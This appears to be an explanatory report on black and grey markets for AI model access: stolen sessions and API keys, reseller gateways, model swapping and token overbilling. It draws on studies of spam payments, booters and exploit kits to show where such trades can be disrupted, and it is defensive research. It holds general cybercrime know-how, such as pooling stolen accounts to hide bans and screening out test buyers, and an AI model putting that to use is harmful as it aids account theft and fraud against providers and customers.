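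Other accounts are stolen. Programs called infostealers copy saved logins from infected computers, including session tokens, the strings that keep a browser signed in. Anyone who copies a working token can often use the account without a password. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one batch of stolen data from 5,871 machines. The batch contained 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired, and 24 working API keys for four AI services. That is only about one working key for every 245 machines, but the thieves had released this batch free to advertise their paid subscriptions.

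Most stolen data is useless to a reseller, so the next step is to sort and check it. Vendors sell software that searches the data for AI accounts and tests which logins still work. Someone who does this tedious work well can presumably sell the results to other resellers. A working login doesn't stay useful for long, because the owner may log out, notice a strange bill or set a spending limit.

The reseller then pools its accounts behind a gateway, a program that forwards each customer's request through whichever account is available. Gateway software usually has a legitimate purpose, such as spreading a company's own requests among several suppliers. For a reseller, it also hides account bans from customers. If a provider closes three of a hundred accounts, the gateway sends the next requests through the other 97 and customers may not notice, which makes the service much more reliable than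 a single stolen account.

Pooling also mixes different customers' requests in the same account. Google's May report describes a second Chinese-linked espionage group, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, using the same kind of software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share the cost. A provider looking at one pooled account may see a student's homework, a company's code and part of an attack, all apparently from one customer.

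At the end of the chain, the reseller issues its own key to the customer. The customer enters the key and the reseller's web address in their software, which otherwise works as before. Some resellers charge by the token, and others sell a number of requests or a monthly plan. Every request passes through the gateway, so the reseller can read and keep it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, some resellers sell customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. If the data sales bring in enough, a reseller can afford to sell access at a loss.

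### A resale operation seen from decoy servers

Some sellers look for AI servers that companies have left open to the internet. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe one such operation. They set up honeypots, decoy servers that record who attacks them, and logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day.

Cohen and Fogel describe three roles. A network of scanning programs finds exposed servers. Machines linked to a marketplace then test what each server can do, typically two to eight hours after the scan. The marketplace sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price, and it advertises on ordinary chat platforms. Cohen and Fogel used a greeting on the site's administration page, among other evidence, to trace the marketplace to somebody who has used at least three aliases.

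Pillar sells protection for companies that run AI systems, and the post ends with a pitch for its product. That doesn't make the logs false, but the figure of 35,000 sessions needs care. A session is one contact with a decoy, not a sale, and it might be only a program connecting and leaving. Cohen and Fogel also say that by late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a different campaign, which was looking for ways into companies' internal systems. An unknown part of the total is therefore unrelated to the marketplace.

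The link between scanning and selling is also weaker than it looks from the three roles. The evidence for it is timing, and Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the marketplace may have read public scan results instead of running the scanners. If so, defenders couldn't remove the scanner as a supplier, because companies that catalogue internet-connected machines publish such results for legitimate reasons.

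Many of the exposed servers ran Ollama, a program for running open models. A thief who finds one gets free use of an open model and somebody else's hardware, but not Claude or GPT. A marketplace that sells dozens of commercial providers' models must have other sources, such as accounts it bought elsewhere or keys that companies left on the exposed servers. Cohen and Fogel give no figures for the marketplace's customers or income. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that somebody was systematically testing exposed servers and that the tests were connected to a shop that sold access.

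### What the customer receives

A reseller can easily swap in a cheaper model, because the customer can't see which one answers a request.

Zhang and colleagues published the first systematic check in March 2026. To find resellers, they began with 2,113 papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 whose authors had shared their code. Of those projects, 92 called a commercial model, 21 of them through a reseller. They then searched a public code library for the resellers' web addresses, found more projects and more resellers, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. This produced the 17 services and 187 papers mentioned earlier.

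Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity. Only one had a valid Chinese company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Resellers evidently fail or disappear quite often, but their customers can move to another by changing a web address and a key.

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services and 24 endpoints, each a connection sold as access to a particular model. They asked each endpoint questions chosen to identify the model by its typical answers. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed this identity check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

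The 45.83% figure covers only three services, though it will often be misread as a share of the market. The researchers picked these services partly because they were popular and offered many models, and they don't extend the figure to the other 14. Fingerprinting is also probabilistic, so a match with a cheaper model supports the suspicion of a swap without proving it. Nor can a match show whether the reseller cheated deliberately or was cheated by its own supplier. Still, whatever the cause, a fall from 84% to 37% is far too large for a customer to dismiss as bad luck.

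*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested newer models at 20 services, all of which offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. Some of the 20 may have had permission to resell. The researchers sent the same knowledge questions to each service and to the official provider and compared how many answers were right.

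Seven of the ten cheap services gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten other services. With so few services, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if price made no difference (p = 0.07), so the result on its own is weak evidence that cheap access is often worse. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from normal to suspicious or the reverse, so a single test doesn't reliably show how a reseller will behave later.

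For identical requests, five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider. The researchers could check account balances at six services and confirmed that one of them charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether that service had added hidden text to the request or had just changed the count. On a short request, the extra tokens can outweigh the advertised discount. At 80% off, a 1,000-token request billed as 5,200 tokens costs more for input than it would at the full official price.

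The researchers screened 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and set-up requests and confirmed no case in which a service had inserted malicious content. However, they chose services that had an English website and accepted cards or PayPal, and left out any that required cryptocurrency, so the worst sellers may well be among the services they left out.

A criminal who pays for a leading model but receives a weak one becomes less dangerous. But the same swap gives a hospital researcher wrong results, and resellers have no reason to limit these swaps to criminals.

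### Deep discounts and rising prices

Google's researchers reported in September 2026 that sellers on dark-web markets offered discounts of up to 97%, even though the average marketplace price of stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during the year (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). The stolen accounts gave access to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin.

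The price of stolen access can rise while the discount stays steep, because the discount is measured against the official price and the rise against an earlier price. If a $200 subscription sold for $3 in January and $6 in September, its price doubled but the discount only fell from 98.5% to 97%. A thief who paid almost nothing for the login can profit at either price.

The average price can also rise without any seller raising prices. If a market sells basic accounts for $5 and premium ones for $20, the average rises from $6.50 to $14 when premium accounts grow from 10% of sales to 60%. A similar shift may have happened as buyers turned to coding tools with expensive subscriptions. The 97% discount is also the largest that Google's researchers found, and other sellers charge far more.

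| Offer | Price as a share of the official one | Reported source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-web access to leading models (IT之家) | As little as 3% | Stolen logins |
| One reseller of Claude (Okta) | 5–15% | Free credit for new accounts |
| The marketplace that Pillar investigated (Cohen and Fogel) | 40–60% | Exposed servers, and probably other sources |
| Ten of the 20 services tested in November 2026 (Wu and colleagues) | 100% or more | Unknown |

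Some of the spread probably reflects differences in reliability. A stolen login may stop working at any time, and Hultquist said that some sellers now offer "guaranteed access", with a free replacement if the provider bans the first account. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* also mentions round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. Some of these promises are surely false, since thieves are making them to advertise. But a seller who means to honour a guarantee must keep spare accounts to replace banned ones and recover the cost from customers.

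Bans can raise prices without putting any sellers out of business. If a seller used to need one account per customer and now needs two, the cost per customer doubles. But if each account costs the seller $1, the increase matters little to a buyer who would otherwise pay $200.

The evidence leans towards rising demand, rather than effective defences, as the reason prices doubled. Mitchell reports a sharp rise in demand, and Hultquist speaks of a growing underground economy. To tell the two explanations apart, a defender would need to know how many accounts are sold. If sales fall as prices rise, supply is probably getting tighter, whereas rising sales would suggest that the trade is growing despite the bans.

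### Ordinary customers

Much reselling serves people who mean no harm. Nearly a quarter of the AI projects in Zhang and colleagues' starting sample used a reseller, and 116 of the 187 papers they eventually found had passed peer review. Given the barriers to buying directly, Zhang and colleagues don't treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers in China who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

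Some customers use resellers to save money and others to get access, and different resellers serve each group. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a forum discussion, a Chinese user reports finding dozens of resellers on the shopping site Taobao that charge a fifth to a tenth of the official price. The user says these resellers draw on subscriptions and cloud credits that Western companies sell below cost or give away. Even a customer with official access might buy from them. The services in Wu and colleagues' study that charge the official price or more must offer something else, such as convenience, a way to pay or access from a blocked region.

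Okta's researchers found that Chinese-language offers appear to outnumber English-language criminal ones and to operate on a much larger scale. That suggests most customers are ordinary users, but Chinese-language offers can also have criminal buyers, and nobody has published a count of customers by purpose.

The number of customers is also a poor guide to how they use the access, because ordinary users could easily be most of the customers but produce a minority of the traffic. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, cites an Anthropic report of a single network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the network to distillation (training one model on another's answers). Mitchell reports that some distillation campaigns against Google's models involved more than 100 million prompts. One campaign of that size sends as many prompts as 100,000 developers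 sending a thousand each.

A graduate student who uses a resold model to debug a program adds no adversarial pressure. But the student's money helps pay for the gateway and the supply of accounts, and the student's requests make an attacker's harder to pick out. Closing resellers, however, would take away a useful tool that students in some countries have no lawful way to replace.

Providers could take some of these customers away from resellers by selling to them directly. That might work for customers who lack a usable payment method or a cheap student plan. In China, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to lift restrictions they keep for legal and security reasons. Direct sales would do less to attract customers who come for the low price, because a provider charging full cost can't match a reseller who sells the provider's free credit for a tenth of its value.

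## Finding the link that is hardest to replace: payments in the spam trade

A reseller that loses a few accounts carries on with the rest, and a GEO agency that loses a publishing account can open another. Anyone who wants to disrupt these businesses needs to know what they would struggle to replace. The most developed method for identifying this comes from research on email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced the spam trade from the advertisement to the bank and compared how easily sellers could replace each link.

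### From an email to a bank in Baku

Most spammers in 2010 worked on commission, like the handbag seller on Twitter. They advertised online shops that sold pills, replica watches or pirated software. The businesses that ran the shops, called affiliate programmes, typically paid the spammers 30% to 50% of each sale.

A single sale could involve suppliers in half a dozen countries. On 27 October 2010, a network of infected computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. It linked to a web address registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A machine in China directed browsers to the shop, which ran on a machine in Brazil, and the checkout page came from Turkey. The payment went to a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India.

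To see whether many sales shared the same suppliers, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. The links came from seven outside sources and from infected machines that the researchers ran themselves. Raw counts would have been misleading because one network of infected computers had sent out more than 13 million worthless addresses to clog the blacklists that spam filters use. These made up about three-quarters of all the addresses collected.

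Next, their software opened the links as a customer's browser would. It recorded each redirection, the company that had registered the address and the servers behind it. The researchers then grouped pages with nearly identical content and matched the groups to affiliate programmes, which kept them from mistaking thousands of shopfronts for separate sellers. About 69,000 addresses belonged to just 45 programmes.

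A shop's web page doesn't show which bank takes the money, so the researchers placed orders to find out. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. The company that issued the cards gave the researchers a record of each transaction, including a number that identifies the shop's bank. All but seven of the 56 orders arrived. The shops had a reason to deliver, because customers who received nothing would dispute the charge, and too many disputes could lead a bank to drop the shop.

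### Share and replacement cost

With this information, the researchers could compare the links on two measures. One is the share of the trade handled by the top few suppliers, which indicates how many companies a defender would have to persuade. The other is the cost of replacing a supplier, in which Levchenko and colleagues include the sales a seller loses until the replacement is in place.

| Link | Share of the top suppliers | What a replacement takes |
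|---|---|---|
| Web address | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the advertised addresses | Under $1 each in bulk, from roughly 900 accredited registrars |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company had just over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month, from thousands of companies |
| Goods | 13 suppliers, with little sharing between pharmacies | Unmeasured, but suppliers are probably plentiful |
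| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

Suppose three registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, had also held 95% of their market. If all three had cancelled the spammers' addresses, the spammers could have bought new ones within minutes from any of the hundreds of other registrars. A defender would have needed nearly every registrar in the world to cooperate to keep the spammers' sites offline.

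Losing a bank is worse. To take card payments, a shop needs a merchant account at a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa or Mastercard. If a customer disputes a charge after the shop has vanished, the bank has to cover the refund, so many banks refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), payment companies willing to take such a business may charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back a tenth of the revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day hold, the bank of a pharmacy taking $500,000 a month would be holding about $300,000 at any time, and the pharmacy could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

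The most concentrated link in a supply chain can be a poor target. In an invented example, 100 sellers each make a profit of $200 a day. Ninety of them buy their web addresses from one registrar, while only 40 use the most popular bank. If the registrar cancels the addresses, each seller pays $10 for a new one and loses a day's profit. The 90 sellers lose $18,900 in total and reopen the next day. If the bank closes its 40 accounts, each seller forfeits $3,000 in held-back revenue and loses another $4,000 in profit during the 20 days it takes to find a new bank. The 40 sellers lose $280,000 in total. The bank closures do nearly 15 times as much damage, even though the bank serves fewer than half as many sellers as the registrar.

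The 95% figure in the real study has some weaknesses. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each bank by the amount of spam that led to it, so a programme that sent a lot of unsuccessful spam counts for more than its earnings justify. They also covered only three kinds of goods and one card network.

The evidence on how scarce willing banks were is mixed. The researchers continued placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes kept their banks, those that switched nearly always moved to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. But McCoy and colleagues, who placed far more orders over a longer period, found 30 banks serving pharmacies and software shops, compared with 13 in the original purchases. Sellers could evidently find new banks when they had to, though five of the 30 handled only one or two orders before disappearing from the data.

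### Closing the shops' bank accounts

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks, which had issued most of the customers' cards, should refuse to pay the few foreign banks that served spammers. A handful of test purchases would be enough to update the list of refused banks faster than a seller could find a new bank. They expected serious political obstacles, although American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in the same way.

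In practice, the owners of counterfeited brands started the process by buying a fake from an online shop and reporting the sale to the card network. The network identified the shop's bank and told it to deal with the account or face fines. Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011, classing online pharmacies as high-risk and requiring banks that signed up new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) suggested that brand owners might do far more against cybercrime by reporting these sales than legislators could with stricter piracy laws.

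McCoy and colleagues could measure the effect because they had started placing orders before the complaints began. They followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over two years, and 429 of their 676 orders succeeded. They also obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints. All but a handful of the accounts that drew complaints went out of use within 30 days.

Accounts also go out of use for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened to their next order after an account with a complaint went out of use and after one without a complaint did.

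| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made it much harder for a programme to stay with its bank, but they did little to stop sales altogether. Among pharmacies, the share with no further successful orders was lower after a complaint (4 of 32 accounts) than without one (26 of 141). Among software shops, it was higher (6 of 16, compared with 8 of 44). These numbers are small, and the brand owners chose whom to complain about, so other differences between the accounts may explain part of the result. A forced change of bank is still expensive, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that programmes often left more than $1 million behind when they moved.

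The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011, a large software manufacturer began complaining about all the programmes that sold its products, and complained again whenever one of them found a new bank. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", where "OEM" was the trade's name for this kind of pirated software. A week later, someone posted that all the programmes had closed. A few had in fact survived, but nothing comparable happened to the pharmacies, which were richer and more experienced and faced less thorough complaints.

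### How the shops adapted

Investigators can link a shop to its bank only by completing a purchase, so the shops tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. McCoy (2016) later described payment companies that had built systems to filter out test purchases and shared their blacklists with one another.

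These checks also put off real customers. After one pharmacy programme began requiring photo identification from new customers, a spammer who advertised for it complained that only about 10% of orders still went through. Even if a defence keeps every investigator out, losing most of a shop's new customers reduces its sales, which is part of what the complainant wants.

Other shops exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Two software programmes removed the complaining manufacturer's products, went on selling pirated copies of everyone else's, and kept their banks. Several pharmacies replaced famous drug names with generic ones to avoid complaints, though they risked customers not recognising the generic names.

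Some shops also lied about what they sold. Every card payment includes a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy orders had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, shops began to use codes for grocers or cosmetics sellers. In the last two months of the study, nearly 70% of pharmacy orders had a wrong code. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements tend not to last, because many banks close such accounts as soon as they learn of them. The person who reports the account doesn't have to own a brand.

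Few shops managed without card payments. Some tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery or Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues reported that software shops had no success with these alternatives. McCoy and colleagues had earlier found that one large pharmacy received over 95% of its revenue through card networks.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

A second test of the idea involved much smaller businesses called booters, websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a fee, usually by subscription. Karami, Park and McCoy note in *Stress Testing the Booters* (2016) that a dedicated merchant account for an illicit business cost $25,000 to $50,000 to set up. Most booters could not afford that. One of the better-known services took in about $35,000 in 18 months, over 99% of it through PayPal.

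Karami and colleagues worked with PayPal to test whether PayPal accounts are a poor target for intervention, given that they are far easier to replace than merchant accounts. From late April to early June 2014, their software checked which PayPal accounts 60 booters were using by reading the account identifier from each payment page, without completing a purchase. They then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them along with any money inside. They analysed the 23 services that could accept PayPal at least half the time before the reports began.

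The average PayPal account's lifespan fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. The share of time that PayPal was unavailable at these services rose from 20% to 63%, and seven of the 23 services closed. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reproduced complaints from the owners, one of whom said that PayPal's account closures had forced them to pay for servers out of their own pockets.

The booters could replace their accounts. They used 133 new ones in the seven weeks after the reports began, compared with 119 in the seven weeks before. One service went through 22. The campaign still hurt them because the researchers kept finding the new accounts, and PayPal could freeze another balance each time. Even an easily replaced link may be hard to sustain if it has to be replaced every three days, provided that the defender can keep up. Keeping up takes the defender considerable effort too. Karami and colleagues acknowledge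 that their test was too short to show whether the effect would last.

The booters also made the new accounts harder to find. Some sent customers to PayPal through another website, so that PayPal couldn't see which booter had sent them. Others stopped showing a payment page and asked customers to request payment details from support staff. This defeated the researchers' software but also put off anyone who wanted to subscribe at once. Most booters also began accepting Bitcoin. At one that accepted only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% of registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two that took PayPal. That booter had been in the news, though, and many people may have registered out of curiosity.

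vDOS, a large booter, provides a longer record because its database leaked in 2016, shortly before its operators' arrest. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that the service earned over $597,000 in two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), citing their analysis, reports that monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before PayPal acted against the service in 2015, and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month.

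The fall was gradual because vDOS found substitutes for PayPal. In August 2015, PayPal brought in $12,458 less than its recent monthly average, while Bitcoin brought in $6,360 more, which made up about half the shortfall. The next month, replacement card processors brought in $18,167. By June 2016 they brought in only $1,700, probably because they dropped vDOS as they learned what it sold. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid through regulated companies such as PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The number of attacks fell by about 40% from its peak. Some of the lost customers may have gone to a rival booter, but the records of a single service can't show whether they did.

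The booters relied on Cloudflare even more widely than on PayPal. All the services in the study used it to protect their own sites from attacks by rivals. The researchers complained to Cloudflare in June 2014 and had received no answer when they wrote their paper. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Cloudflare's position was that it would respond to proper requests from law enforcement, but that judging its customers itself would lead to censorship. A defender can do little through even a dominant supplier unless that supplier has a reason to act. Visa's member banks had a reason because they faced fines, and PayPal had one because its own terms forbade the business.

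### How sellers of AI manipulation take payment

No one seems to have traced payments for AI manipulation as thoroughly as Levchenko and colleagues did for spam. The best data are on access resellers. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 16 accept Alipay or WeChat Pay, the two big Chinese payment apps. Three accept USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, one accepts PayPal, and one accepts credit cards. The money usually goes to an individual.

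This resembles the spam trade's dependence on three banks, but only on the first measure. Nobody has measured how long a reseller needs to replace an Alipay or WeChat account. Opening a personal account presumably involves fewer checks than opening a merchant account for a risky business, and a seller could perhaps ask a relative to receive the money. The booters' PayPal accounts are therefore a closer comparison than the pharmacies' banks. Closing a reseller's account once would probably achieve little, but closing each new one within days might drive some sellers out.

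That would require the two Chinese companies to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the resellers violate Chinese rules on AI services as well as the model providers' terms, so the companies might have grounds to act. It is doubtful that they would do so at the request of an American AI company. The sample also leans heavily towards services that researchers in China use, so it provides little evidence about resellers elsewhere.

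Criminal sellers more often use cryptocurrency, but some take ordinary payments. Lin and colleagues used cryptocurrency to pay for three unrestricted chatbots. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* reports that the marketplace linked to exposed AI servers accepted cryptocurrency or PayPal.

GEO agencies probably invoice clients and receive bank transfers, like other consultancies. Western firms that sell monthly tracking subscriptions presumably take card payments. The free tools, such as the code for memory-planting buttons and the gateway software that resellers run, have no payments to interrupt.

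### Where card rules would help

Card networks could do the most about resellers that take cards or PayPal and cheat their customers. Charging for Claude and supplying a cheaper model is close to selling counterfeit goods. Anthropic could buy access, test which model answers, and complain as the trademark owner. Sellers of stolen access are also an easy case in principle, since no bank wants to defend taking payments for stolen goods.

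A reseller that delivers the real model through its own accounts is a harder case, because it breaks the provider's terms but gives the customer the genuine product. Visa's 2011 rules gave counterfeit goods and unlawfully sold prescription drugs as examples of illegal sales, and a bank could reasonably question whether a breach of contract counts as one. Even if a complaint succeeded, the reseller could drop Claude and keep selling GPT, just as the software shops kept their banks by dropping one manufacturer's products. The AI companies would therefore need to complain together.

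These rules would have little effect on GEO agencies. The client usually gets the articles it paid for, so it has no reason to dispute the charge. The people the articles mislead aren't party to the payment and don't know about it. Even if a regulator ruled a campaign unlawful and the agency's bank closed its account, the agency could probably find another bank more easily than an online pharmacy could.

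Card networks can't reach sellers who take only cryptocurrency, but forcing more sellers to rely on it may still help, since booters lost customers when this happened to them. The effect would probably be smaller on a criminal forum today, where buyers are used to paying in cryptocurrency, than it was on teenagers with PayPal accounts in 2014. It might be larger for resellers whose customers are ordinary programmers with credit cards.

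### Running a test-purchase study

A defender who wants to know where AI-manipulation sellers are vulnerable could repeat the spam researchers' procedure at modest cost:

1. Choose one kind of seller and write down how the search will find them. A search limited to sellers who take cards will make cards look important.
2. Group shopfronts that share page templates, support contacts or payment accounts, so that one operator with ten websites counts once.
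3. Obtain legal advice and an ethics review, and arrange for a card issuer to supply the full transaction records, which include the identity of the seller's bank.
4. Place small orders, with a separate card for each. Record the payee, the bank, the business code and whether the product arrives.
5. Calculate the share of the top few suppliers at each link, by number of sellers and, if possible, by sales.
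6. Repeat the orders every month. When a seller loses a payment account, the time until the next successful order shows how long a replacement takes.

A failed order in the last step could mean that the seller has lost its bank or that it has recognised the buyer. McCoy and colleagues used sellers' announcements and forum posts to tell the two apart. They also needed cards from several issuers, because some shops had learned to reject cards from the issuer the researchers used most.

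Researchers who pay criminals as part of a study need to show some restraint. Levchenko and colleagues bought only non-prescription products and software they already had a licence for, and they told the software publisher what they were doing. They paid no programme more than $277. Their university's ethics board considered the study outside its remit because it had no human subjects, so they relied on university lawyers and their own judgement. Karami and colleagues spent less than $140 in total on subscriptions and cancelled their planned tests of one booter when they learned that it used infected computers.

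Buying AI access from a reseller may violate the model provider's terms, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They made only as many requests as their statistics required and reported the results to the providers. If the access is stolen, each request adds to a victim's bill, so a researcher should record the payment details and stop before using the service. If the payment page already identifies the account, as PayPal's did in 2014, the researcher doesn't need to buy anything.

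A test purchase from a GEO agency could do more harm than one from a pill shop, because the agency might publish hundreds of misleading articles that real people's assistants would read. An investigator could instead ask for a quote and an invoice, which should name the receiving bank, and stop before paying. A dissatisfied client, such as the removals company that struggled to get its money back, might also agree to share its payment records.

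## Removing shared tools: the record of exploit kits

Sellers can share software, just as they can share banks, so a defender might hope to stop many of them at once by removing a program they all use. The best-documented attempts involve exploit kits, programs that infected people's computers through flaws in their web browsers. Criminals could rent a kit without understanding those flaws. Russian police made arrests in 2013 and 2016 that each time took the leading kit off the market.

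### How the kits were sold

A developer wrote the kit and kept adding exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Customers rented the kit and supplied the malicious program they wanted installed, such as one that stole bank passwords. Other businesses sold traffic, sending visitors to the kit from hacked websites, pop-ups and advertisements. When a visitor arrived, the kit checked the browser and its plug-ins (add-ons such as Adobe's Flash player, which ran videos and games) and chose an exploit to match. If the exploit worked, the kit installed the customer's program.

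Customers bought early kits for a one-off fee. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, let them rent a server with the kit already installed, while its developer managed web addresses and updates. Krebs on Security (2016) puts the rent at $500 to $700 a month, plus $50 for a service that hid the customer's program from antivirus software. It also cites a Russian security firm's estimate that the developer had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. If 1,000 customers had each held even the cheapest yearly licence, at about $1,500, they would have paid $125,000 a month in total, so the customer count probably includes many people who had stopped paying.

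Renting made sense because few customers could have afforded good exploits on their own. In January 2013, a broker who worked with Blackhole's developer had $100,000 to spend on flaws that software makers didn't yet know about, and soon doubled that budget.

A customer's profit depended heavily on how many visitors the kit infected. In *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) found a traffic business that paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits. They also found screenshots from Blackhole's control panel that showed the kit infecting 9% to 14% of visitors. A thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain sold for $100 to $180, according to Thomas and colleagues.

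Suppose a customer buys 1,000 visits for $3, infects 12% of the visitors and sells each infected computer for 14 cents. The customer takes in $16.80 and keeps $13.80 after paying for the traffic. At that rate, it takes about 36,000 visits to cover $500 in rent for the kit. If the kit infects only 2% of visitors, the same 1,000 visits bring in $2.80, less than the $3 they cost.

### How much depended on Blackhole

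Grier and colleagues measured how many malicious websites relied on each kit. In spring 2012 they obtained 77,353 web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service had detected infecting visitors. They ran about 10,000 malicious programs from such pages in an isolated laboratory and found 32 families of malware. They could usually recognise a kit from the format of its links, which stayed the same no matter who rented the kit.

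Just over 47% of the domains where visitors started led to a recognisable kit: 28% led to Blackhole and 10% to Incognito, the next largest. Another 49% linked straight to a malicious program, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved. Without those, Blackhole's share is about 57%. The paper's summary attributes 92% of the malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure seems to include the direct links. These are all shares of domains or addresses, not of infected computers, so a kit that reached visitors through a few popular websites could have infected more people than its share suggests.

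The domains that hosted the exploits were disposable, with a median life of 2.5 hours. Google listed only a minority of them, and took a median of 17 hours to flag those. Blocking the domains was therefore a bit like cancelling a spammer's web addresses. The kit seemed more like the spammer's bank because so many customers shared it, but Grier and colleagues expected other kits to take over if one disappeared.

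### After the arrest of Blackhole's developer

In October 2013 Russian police arrested Dmitry Fedotov, the developer of the Blackhole exploit kit, along with several associates. A Moscow court later sentenced Fedotov to seven years in a penal colony.

Blackhole declined quickly after its developer's arrest. *Sweet Orange exploit kit was new king*, by Cisco's research team Talos, reports that use of the kit fell to almost nothing after 9 October. Its exploits were soon about a week and a half old, whereas the developer had changed them more often. Spam campaigns that relied on Blackhole also fell off and had not recovered two weeks later, according to SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest*. The arrest was not the only cause, since Sophos' *Is the Blackhole exploit kit finished* (2013) found that the kit was already in decline.

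By mid-2014, about eight months after the arrest, the number of active exploit kits had fallen by 87%, according to Cisco (2014). Two rival kits, Fiesta and Neutrino, had become more active, but no kit had become the clear leader.

Shortly after news of the arrest leaked, Blackhole's business partner, an exploit broker, announced a budget of $450,000 to build a new kit. Biasini, a researcher at Talos, describes an arms race among kit developers after Fedotov's arrest. Within a few years, Angler had replaced Blackhole as the leading kit that criminals could rent. *A closer look at the Angler exploit kit*, from Sophos, dates Angler to late 2013, and Biasini considers it far more sophisticated than Blackhole.

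### The disappearance of Angler

Angler began as one gang's private tool. Kaspersky Lab's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) says that a Russian group known as Lurk built it to steal from Russian companies and banks, and started renting it out in 2013. Kaspersky Lab, a security company that helped with the investigation, thinks Lurk did so partly because it needed money to pay for staff and servers after makers of banking software improved their security and theft became less profitable. If so, better security for Russian banks helped give criminals elsewhere a new supplier.

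In early summer 2016, Russian police arrested suspected members of Lurk, and the Angler exploit kit disappeared within a week. Malwarebytes' *A look at the Angler-less exploit kit scene* (2016) found that ten days after Angler disappeared, another kit, Neutrino, had mostly filled the gap. Loeb (2016) reported that Neutrino's operators had doubled the rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month and stopped offering weekly rentals. In a later post, Loeb (2016) noted that by September a third kit, RIG, had replaced Neutrino in several large campaigns.

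These kits were competing for a much smaller market. *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016), by the security company Proofpoint, estimated in June that exploit-kit traffic had fallen 96% since the start of April. Two major criminal groups seemed to have suspended their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino, which may not have worked as well. Loeb (2016) cites Proofpoint figures showing that traffic in the third quarter was 93% below that of the first.

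Angler had a replacement within days, but almost two years later there was far less business for any kit. Proofpoint's *A Quiet Quarter Ends With a Bang* (2017) reports that activity in early 2017 was still less than a tenth of its peak. Traffic fell by a further 31% in the last quarter of 2017, according to Proofpoint, and by 71% in the quarter after that (Proofpoint, 2018). Together, these two falls cut the remaining traffic by 80% in six months.

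### Arrests, browsers and Flash

The arrests can't explain the whole decline, which began before them. Cisco (2017) found that exploit-kit activity had been falling since January 2016, and Proofpoint saw Angler's traffic drop sharply from mid-May. Another leading kit, Nuclear, vanished shortly after two research teams published studies of it.

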